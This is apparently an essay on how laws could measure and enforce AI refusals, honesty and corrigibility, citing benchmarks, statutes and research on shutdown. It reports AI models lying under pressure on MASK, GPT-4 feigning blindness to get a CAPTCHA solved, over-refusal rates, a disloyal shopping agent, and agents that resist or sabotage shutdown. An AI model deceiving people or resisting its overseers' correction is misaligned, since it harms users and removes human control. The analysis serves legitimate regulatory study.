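Whether people can agree on a question bank depends mostly on the category. Suppose two groups of chemists separately wrote 500 questions that a model should refuse because the answers would help someone make a nerve agent. The law could name the substances, and the groups would probably agree on nearly all of each other's questions. Few people have a legitimate need for the answers, so refusing a borderline request does little harm.

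If two groups of doctors wrote 500 questions to draw out "harmful advice", they would disagree much more, because the same advice, such as fasting for three days, can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. A model's refusal rate on those questions would mostly measure how closely its refusals match the question writers' views of what is harmful.

China applies its numerical limits to harder categories and has none specifically for biological or chemical weapons, the subject best suited to one. In 2024, TC260 told companies to pay attention to the risk that AI could help create such weapons, but did not set a test for it. The 2025 standard's list of 31 risks does not mention them.

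Even this subject has unclear cases, as *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) showed by testing 19 models on protein design. It used 47 sets of three prompts. Each set asks for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one that is a toxin or comes from an organism under strict controls. In May 2026, the models' overall refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The lowest rate was not obviously too low, because a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards a treatment. The benchmark also included 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse those.

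An overall refusal rate does not show whether a model refuses the right things, so they also used a measure called Youden's J. In this setting it is roughly

J = refusal rate on dangerous prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts.

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing, and 1 if it refuses all the dangerous prompts and none of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dangerous prompts. A model that barely met both Chinese limits would score 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on its company's question banks. That is higher than any model scored in *RefusalBench*, probably because prompts that differ only in the protein are harder to separate than questions a company has sorted into two banks itself.

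The study also gives reasons to specify the test precisely. Half of the 18 frontier models (the 19th model was an older one, for comparison) tended to hedge but still help with the most dangerous group of prompts, which a count of refusals would miss. When Weidener and colleagues changed the system instructions on a smaller set of prompts, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models tested and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three others.

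A narrow category needs a much stricter limit than 95%. If a model refused a request for nerve agent instructions 95% of the time, and each attempt were independent, somebody who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer. A stricter limit requires a larger test. If a model refuses all of 300 questions, a regulator can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions with no failures. Testing a model on that many questions is practical, but the graders would have to make almost no mistakes.

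An agency could probably write a standard that satisfied the Sixth Circuit if it included a named list of weapons, a fixed set of questions or a program that generates them, a written rule for partial answers, and a limit on over-refusal. The standard would cover only a small part of what people want models to refuse. It would also measure only refusals of direct questions, so the agency would need a separate check of how models respond to determined attackers.

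### Self-harm protocols

American legislators have taken a different approach to conversations about suicide, where a bare refusal can do harm. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs. An operator may not offer one unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

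New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is similar. It requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and for referring users to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Both laws mainly regulate procedure. A court can easily check whether a company has a protocol and, in California, whether the company has published it. Neither law sets a maximum rate of harmful replies. If a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm despite the protocol, the company can argue that it maintained one, as SB 243 requires. The user's family can argue that a protocol that often fails is not a protocol "for preventing" such content. A court would then have to judge how good the protocol was, which is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care.

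The referral requirement is the part of these laws that regulates output, and it would be fairly easy to test. A laboratory could send a chatbot messages that express suicidal thoughts, and ordinary code could check whether each reply contained a hotline number. Choosing the messages is again the difficult part. "I want to kill myself" clearly requires a referral, but "I'm so tired of all this" may come from somebody thinking about suicide or somebody who has had a long week at work.

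A chatbot could also pass such a test and still do harm. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help, and a test that checked only for referrals would have passed each of those replies.

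## Honesty: separating false statements from lies

Unlike a refusal, a lie can't be recognized from the reply alone, because it depends on what the model represents as true. Lawmakers can look for a way to measure what a model believes or regulate something easier to check, and the word "honest" is loose enough to cover either approach.

### Four things a law might mean

An honesty law might be about accuracy, which is the share of a model's statements that are true. It might be about calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among the answers to which a calibrated model attaches a confidence of p, a fraction p are correct:

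P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p.

A model that assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, and gets 70 right, is overconfident. A model that gets most answers wrong can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is equally low. One answer can't prove bad calibration, since even a well-calibrated model should get one in ten of its 90% confidence answers wrong. A customer therefore couldn't prove a violation from one wrong answer, although a laboratory could from a thousand answers.

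The law might instead prohibit lying. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, an early proposal for regulating what AI systems say, write truthfulness and honesty as conditions on every statement S:

truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

A model that never states anything meets both conditions, so a law would also have to require answers, as the Chinese refusal standard does.

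Or the law might prohibit misleading people, which depends on what the listener ends up believing.

If a chatbot gives a traveller last year's train time because the railway never updated its website, the answer is inaccurate, but the chatbot has not lied. It has misled the traveller only if the law's definition of misleading includes accidents.

A true answer can also be dishonest. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (*Honesty and Its Limits*, 2026) borrow an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before John asked. A sales chatbot could mislead a buyer in the same way by answering a question about a car's past accidents with the date of its last inspection.

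False statements are expected in role-play. If a user asks a model to play the murderer in a detective story and the murderer denies the crime, nobody is supposed to believe it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss bluffing in poker, which is dishonest as an assertion but not as a move in the game. A companion chatbot whose persona claims to be human is a harder case, because a lonely user may not treat the conversation as a game.

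Well-informed people disagree on some questions, such as whether a high minimum wage reduces employment, and no examiner can mark an answer to them right or wrong. A model can still answer such a question dishonestly, by overstating its confidence or leaving out the evidence on one side.

| Case | Accurate? | Calibrated? | Free of lies? | Not misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date train time | No | One answer can't show | Yes | Only if the law excuses accidents |
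| True answer that dodges the question | Yes | One answer can't show | Yes | No |
| Murderer's denial in a game | No | Does not apply | Yes | Yes, if the user knows it is a game |
| Minimum wage | Nobody can score it | Nobody can score it | Depends on the model's belief | Depends on what it leaves out |

### How courts prove that people lie

Courts cannot observe a person's beliefs directly either, but they regularly decide fraud cases. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tram company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. That right depended on the government's consent, which the directors honestly expected, but the government mostly refused. The House of Lords held that they had not committed fraud, because fraud requires a speaker to make a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or without caring whether it is true. American law is broadly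 similar. Juries infer what a defendant believed from emails, motives and conduct, such as selling shares while recommending them to others.

When a company makes a statement, a court must also decide whose belief counts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, the First Circuit let a jury add up what different employees knew. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a securities case, the Fifth Circuit refused to combine employees' knowledge and looked at the individual officials behind the statement. Neither approach suits a chatbot's sentence, since usually no employee wrote it or knew about it.

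Advertising law has less trouble because it mostly doesn't require proof of intent. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so an advertiser can break the law with a claim it sincerely believed. When a competitor sues over an advertisement that is true but misleading, it usually has to present a survey of what consumers understood. A regulator could test a chatbot similarly, by showing its answers to several hundred shoppers and asking what they now believe about the car. The survey would measure beliefs, but repeating it with similar shoppers should give a similar result.

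In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, a finding that did not depend on what the chatbot believed.

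Silence is usually lawful unless the relationship creates a duty to speak. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. Everything the agent tells the user may be true, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty that agents owe the people they act for. An AI agent's records could prove such a breach by showing that it found the cheaper offer and didn't report it.

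### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a rule for AI statements in general that does not depend on what the system believes. It would ban "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to recognise this. An adjudicator would first decide how likely the statement was to be false, taking into account how confidently the system made it. The adjudicator would then ask whether AI systems of the time, given the same information, could have recognised that likelihood. The system's reason for making the statement would not matter. Other bodies could certify systems before release.

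Evans and colleagues give several reasons not to base rules on what an AI system believes. A developer that wanted its system to lie could make the system so hard to interpret that nobody could tell what it believed. In a network of connected systems, the one that speaks may sincerely repeat a falsehood that the others have the information to correct, like a company spokesperson whose colleagues haven't told her the facts. And if a law only requires a model to say what it believes, a developer can comply by making it believe something false. For example, a supplement company could train its chatbot on fake studies until the chatbot sincerely recommended the pills. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion.

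Under Evans and colleagues' rule, the chatbot with the old train time probably would not be at fault, since it had no better source. On disputed questions, a system could defend almost any view if it expressed suitable doubt and acknowledged what others think. They would even allow it to suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

Misleading truths would be legal too, and the suggested remedy is to ask more questions. A user could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether an outside auditor would call the conversation misleading. A false answer to either question could be a violation. American perjury law puts a similar burden on the questioner. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a film producer was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had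 one in Zurich, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account in Geneva. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the answer was literally true, and said that the lawyer should have pressed him. That is reasonable to expect of a lawyer, but less so of a used-car buyer who has no reason to be suspicious.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what is false. Evans and colleagues admit that political interests could take control of the adjudicators and use them for censorship or propaganda. They would limit the danger by targeting only egregious falsehoods and keeping many rulings provisional. In the United States, the adjudicators would also face the same First Amendment challenge as a general honesty law.

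The proposal is also less objective than it looks. "Unacceptably likely" and "should have been able to recognise" set a standard of reasonable care, but compare an AI system with other AI systems rather than with a prudent company. Two experts could disagree about what a typical model would have detected, just as the experts in *LabMD* might have disagreed about whether a security program needed a particular measure.

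The rule treats ignorance and lying alike. The difference may not matter to a customer who loses money on a false warranty claim, but it matters a lot to someone judging whether a model is safe. Better information can cure ignorance, while a model that lies to customers may also lie to its testers. The rule would also miss lies about anything the adjudicator could not investigate.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that worries about training models to be honest come from too simple an idea of honesty. On their account, an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. What this requires depends on the speaker's role, and the roles of AI systems are still unclear. A general honesty statute would therefore leave unclear what it requires of them. A legislature could avoid this problem by writing separate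 duties for familiar roles, such as a shop's sales chatbot and a buyer's shopping agent.

### Asking for the belief first

MASK, the honesty benchmark from Ren and colleagues, addresses the question that *Truthful AI* avoids. Each item starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model receives a "pressure prompt", such as a request to write a press statement in which the truth would be awkward. Separately, it answers the same question three times without pressure, along with two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. The benchmark counts a statement made under pressure as a lie only if these answers agree with one another and the statement contradicts them.

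Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 items, a third of which they keep private to detect models that have learned the public ones. Of the ten models whose results they list individually, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of items, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. The models are now old, but the finding is still a good argument against using accuracy as a substitute for honesty.

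The headline score also needs careful reading. It counts everything except a lie as honest, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%. But none of the models in the main results was openly honest on more than 46% of items. For Claude, at least

100 − 26.6 − 46 = 27.4%

of items must have ended in an evasive reply or no consistent belief. A developer could raise its score by making its model vaguer. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made MASK a release criterion, with a dishonesty rate that had to stay below one in two. Eight of the ten listed models would already have met that limit.

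An elicited belief may not yet satisfy the Sixth Circuit's requirement that a test rely on instruments, because the grader model still makes too many mistakes. Its task is promising, since it only has to decide whether a reply says that the poverty rate was above 5%, and people should agree on that. But when Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the final verdicts matched the automatic ones only 86.4% of the time. At that rate, about 200 of the 1,500 verdicts would be open to dispute. Newer graders are probably more accurate, but an agency would have to demonstrate that.

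A deeper problem is that the benchmark infers the model's beliefs from what it says when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie. A model that told the same lie with or without such a reason would look honest but mistaken, as would the supplement chatbot. Intent is also built into the test items rather than measured. The items exclude obvious role-play, disputed topics and lies by omission, which are three of the harder problems. Ren and colleagues have some support for inferring belief this way. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had told the truth, its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time, though those answers are also statements by the model being tested.

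MASK measures contradiction fairly directly. A statute could avoid the words "lie" and "believe" and say that a model must not assert to a customer the opposite of what it answers when asked neutrally. A test of that rule could probably meet the Sixth Circuit's definition if it had a frozen grader, a low error rate and a limit on evasive replies. The test would measure only consistency, so a model that gave the same false answer in both settings would pass.

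*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a group of MASK items that put the relevant fact in the model's private instructions and then encourage it to tell the user something else. Nobody has to elicit or infer the model's belief, because the fact is already in the instructions. Many commercial chatbots are similar in that the shop supplies the prices and the warranty terms.

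### Guessing when the model does not know

A model that invents an answer has not necessarily lied, but it has usually expressed more confidence than it should. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures this with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and works out how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know:

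guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + admissions of ignorance).

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. Its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

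A regulator could turn this into a standard much more easily than it could MASK. The questions have known answers, and a grader only has to sort replies into right, wrong and "I don't know". The range from 4% to 59% also suggests that a low rate is achievable, which matters for practicability.

The guessing rate has to be read alongside accuracy, however. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 20, giving about 12 wrong answers. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 25% of the other 60, giving 15 wrong answers despite its lower guessing rate. A legal limit on guessing would therefore also need a minimum for correct answers. Otherwise, a developer could comply by having its model answer "I don't know" to every question.

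### Truthfulness as a contract term

The US government has tried to require truthfulness in the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. One of these, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable evidence is incomplete or contradictory. This principle covers accuracy and something like calibration, but does not mention belief.

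Under the other principle, "ideological neutrality", models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A breach of this rule for developers would be the easiest to prove in court, because it depends on what people at a company intended, and they leave emails and training instructions as evidence. Such records can't establish which views count as "ideological dogmas".

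The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) puts the order into practice mostly through paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a published description of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency may ask for more, including the system instructions and any benchmark scores for bias, honesty or accuracy. The memorandum does not name a benchmark or set a pass mark. It also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, which rules out most of the tests that a deposited copy would allow. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

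Each agency then has to write its own contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause defining a truth-seeking system as one "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, not that the outputs will be true. If the department reasonably decides that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it must give the contractor time to fix the problem before withholding payment.

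The clause requires neutrality tests such as prompt pairs, in which a tester asks the same question about, say, two political parties and compares the answers. These tests are repeatable, but they measure symmetry. If one of two politicians has a fraud conviction and the other does not, an accurate model will describe them differently, and a test that penalizes the difference will conflict with truth-seeking. The clause also does not make clear who writes the tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". Separately, the department tells its contracting officers to state the intended use of each system and set minimum accuracy thresholds. This is more promising, because both sides can check an accuracy threshold for one defined job.

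The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, began with stronger language, then softened it. In March 2026, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed that a system "must be truthful", although the contractor would only have to make "commercial efforts" to ensure this. GSA could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to disclose. If GSA ended the contract because the system broke the principles, the contractor would owe the reasonable costs of removing it. A June draft also required the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and to explain the basis for its finding, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

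The final version drops "must be truthful". Its replacement, quoted in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritizes "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Under the same sentence, the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty", though presumably the model is meant to do so. It is unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough for this requirement. The government may still test for truthfulness and for "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time. The contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. The clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

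Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how unworkable the original requirement was "both technically and contractually". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, who does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a civil liberties group, thinks an administration with a political agenda could still read the new wording broadly.

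Secret benchmarks would be hard to defend in a regulation, because *Paccar* entitles vehicle makers to criteria they can rely on. A government buyer has more freedom, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. But vague terms are still a risk for contractors. Under the federal False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The falsehood must be material to payment, and the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to identify these requirements as material. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a company acted knowingly depends on what it actually believed. So a contractor could face serious liability if it billed for a truthful model while its staff were telling one another in writing that the model made up case law. The court would have to judge what the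 staff believed, which courts are used to doing.

### Duties a court could check

Breaches of an honesty duty are easiest to prove when the truth is already on record. A legislature could prohibit a sales chatbot from contradicting the prices and terms its operator has given it, and a court would need only the instructions and the transcript to find a breach. The legislature could also require an AI agent to report its own actions accurately, so that it could not claim to have run a safety check unless it had. Courts could settle most disputes from the agent's logs if the law required the operator to keep them.

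Requiring disclosure that a chatbot is an AI is easier still, because the correct answer is the same in every conversation. California's first law on the subject, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but it requires intent. Most newer laws have no intent requirement. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, and a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation with an AI companion and every three hours after that. Utah requires a business that uses a chatbot with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems so that people know they are dealing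 with an AI, unless that is obvious.

A laboratory could test any of these rules in an afternoon by checking for the notice on the screen, asking "Are you a real person?" in a few hundred different ways, and counting the denials. The rules are also fairly safe from constitutional challenge, because American courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about its own service. Lawmakers would need to decide in advance how to treat role-play, since a user may ask a character never to admit to being an AI. They could accept a permanent label on the screen in such cases, or require the model to break character when somebody sincerely asks.

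Laws about companion chatbots protect the user, but an AI agent also deals with strangers. In a test described in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the model pretended to be visually impaired while trying to persuade a worker hired online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law encourages human agents to reveal whom they represent, so that the other side knows who is liable and can decide whether to deal with the person represented. A human agent who conceals this can end up personally bound by the contract. Because software can't be bound by a contract, there is a good case for requiring an AI agent to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A restaurant that took a booking from such an agent would then know whom to charge for a no-show.

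## Corrigibility: separating a working off switch from a willing model

A law on corrigibility could require operators to be able to stop their models, which depends on their equipment and staff, or require models not to oppose being stopped, which depends on how the models behave. Corrigibility looks easier to regulate than honesty because anyone can see whether a machine has stopped. But seeing it stop doesn't show whether the model would have cooperated, since cutting the power to a server stops the model on it either way. Nearly all the shutdown provisions that legislators have written so far are about the operator's equipment.

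### The parts of corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea as a research problem. It defines a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. The agent does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least to tell the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates new systems, so any system it builds must also be corrigible.

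A legislature could regulate parts of this definition separately. Take the AI agent that is booking travel for twelve people when the office manager intervenes:

| Part | Example of a breach | What a tester could record |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when told | The agent books three more flights | The time from the command to the agent's last action |
| Not interfering with oversight | It switches off the manager's alerts | Changes to a fixed list of monitoring controls |
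| Not resisting modification | The manager lowers the hotel budget, and the agent keeps using the old one | Whether later bookings follow the new limit |
| Passing these traits on | A second agent that it started goes on booking hotels | Everything it started that is still running |

Ordinary code could score all four in a simple case like this one. Resistance to modification gets harder to judge when the agent can argue. If it warns the manager that the new budget rules out every hotel near the conference, it is giving her useful information, which a law should allow. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing them". A tester would have to judge which influence is inappropriate. To apply the ban on deceiving programmers, the tester would again have to establish what a model believes, which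 is difficult.

### What shutdown laws require

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before they began training a very expensive model, to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

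A tester could check most of this with instruments, but "promptly" would fail the Sixth Circuit's definition. People could time a shutdown at 40 minutes and still disagree about whether that was prompt. The legislature could have fixed this by setting a limit in minutes.

"Full" needs some care too. Suppose a model runs on 10,000 servers, and each independently fails to respond to the shutdown command one time in a thousand. The chance that every server stops is

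0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. If the operator can also cut the power to each server through a separate system that is equally reliable, the chance rises to 99%. A rule would have to specify whether a few stragglers count as a failure, and whether the operator may use a backup method.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in the electricity supply. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can use a "stop" button or similar procedure to make them "come to a halt in a safe state". This duty was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for most uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

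Anyone can press the button and see whether the system halts, but what counts as a safe state depends on what the system does. A program that ranks job applicants can just stop, while one that controls a water pump may need to leave the pump running at a steady speed. Engineers could define a safe state for each type of product and test for it, but Article 14 does not define these states, so by itself it would not meet the Sixth Circuit's definition.

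An early version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a plan for running the facility without it. Legislators removed both duties. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), now in force, requires the operator only to write a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes a recognized framework into account, and the operator can do this after deploying the system. The original shutdown duty needed only a specific time limit to be measurable, but the enacted duty has no result to measure, since a facility could have a sensible policy and no way to disconnect its AI.

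The most detailed text is a bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, and its sponsor wanted it passed before the session ended.

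An inspector could test each of these capabilities by having the company use it and then sending the model requests. The bill sets no time limit for the capability, but the department could add one by rule. After an emergency order, the department would use audits, data from the company's systems or an on-site inspection to verify compliance. A live drill would interrupt paying customers, so the department might test one data center at a time.

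The bill addresses the model's own conduct mainly through its definition of an incident. A company would have to report to the department within 15 days if, for instance, something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down, or a model concealed "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system. (New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report models that subvert their controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.) Logs could show that a model hid an action, but finding that it hid an intention would require interpretation.

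A company would therefore not violate the bill merely because its model resisted shutdown, as long as the company reported the event and could still turn the model off. The definition also excludes events in structured testing, so a model could sabotage its shutdown in every laboratory trial without the company having to report it. The bill followed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

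For a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers, it may be enough for the law to require a reliable off switch. But a shutdown drill with a cooperative model doesn't show whether the switch would work if the model resisted. Soares and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable systems "may be very difficult to correct without their cooperation". If that is right, an operator's ability to shut a model down will eventually depend on the model's willingness to be shut down. An off switch, like a recall, also can't reach downloaded copies.

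### What the mathematics can promise

Soares and colleagues studied why an agent might resist in the first place. They imagined an agent that scores points for its task and, if somebody presses its shutdown button, scores points for shutting down instead. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent expects

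0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points.

If it can give up one point of its task score to reduce that chance to 10%, it expects

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 points,

so it gains by interfering. If shutting down is worth 20 points, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Making both outcomes worth 10 removes both incentives in this example. However, the agent must also tell the truth and build only corrigible successors, and Soares and colleagues knew of no scoring rule that met all their requirements.

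They were sceptical about adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent with a reason to avoid correction would look for a way that the penalty's definition did not cover. They therefore wanted an agent with no incentive to resist at all. A legislature that listed forbidden forms of resistance would have the same problem with loopholes.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, proposes one way to get an agent that is willing to be switched off. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the robot is unsure whether an action would help, the human's decision gives it useful information. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the action gains 10 points and a 40% chance that it loses 10. Acting at once is then worth 2 points on average. Waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is worth 6, because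 the human prevents the bad outcome.

The robot's deference depends on how reliable it thinks the human is. If the human chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 3 points, though that is still better than acting. But if the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 points and waiting for the same human is worth 6, so it acts without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) discusses this problem and the opposite one, in which a robot with too much uncertainty asks so often that it is useless. A compliance test would have to specify how competent the simulated operator appears, because an agent that defers to a careful laboratory technician might not defer to a customer who keeps changing their mind.

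*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The goals are weighted so that success at the task cannot make up for violating a safety goal. In a one-round version of the off-switch game, an agent that maximizes the weighted total always waits for approval. The proof assumes that the agent does maximize this total and that the task's value has a known limit. To prove that people also benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that an overseer always switches the agent off when its action looks worse than a shutdown.

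A real agent would learn its goals from data and get them slightly wrong. For one round, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ C × (e_plan + 4 × e_score),

where e_plan is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, e_score is the largest error in its learned score, and C gets smaller as the safety margins between the weights grow. This looks like something a regulator could use, since it turns two errors into a limit on the failure rate. But e_score is the largest error across every situation the agent could face, and a test can measure only the errors in the situations it includes.

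The version for many rounds rests on a much more restrictive assumption. It uses a discount factor γ, which is how much the agent values a point in the next round compared with a point now. Each safety margin has to exceed a quantity that depends on γ. Let a be the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, the smallest of the four safety weights. One of the margins is less than a, while the quantity it must exceed is more than 8a × γ/(1 − γ). Both can be true only if

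8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ < 1/9.

The agent must therefore care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one, which would make it bad at planning travel. The upper limit on the failure rate also rises quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, it includes a factor of about 1.1 billion after ten rounds. The real failure rate could be far lower, but a regulator could not certify an agent based on this theorem.

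Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could run some other program and violate corrigibility only if that program finishes. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in all cases. An engineer may still be able to verify a particular agent, especially one built to be easy to check.

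According to Nayebi, verification becomes feasible if the checker examines only a fixed number of steps. The checker could even report just "safe" or "unsafe" without revealing the model's weights. But because it works by sampling, in practice it can't distinguish an agent that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves too rarely to show up in the samples. Nayebi thinks this could work for tests of a few thousand tokens and lists agents that use tools for hours as an unsolved problem.

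All these proofs are about agents that maximize a defined score. Nobody has shown that a commercial language model works this way, so the proofs are more useful as a guide to what might go wrong than as evidence about a product.

### From clean tests to a disposition

Without a proof, a regulator has to rely on tests. As with refusals, 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1% in situations like those tested. If customers gave the agent 200,000 stop commands a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 200 failures a day.

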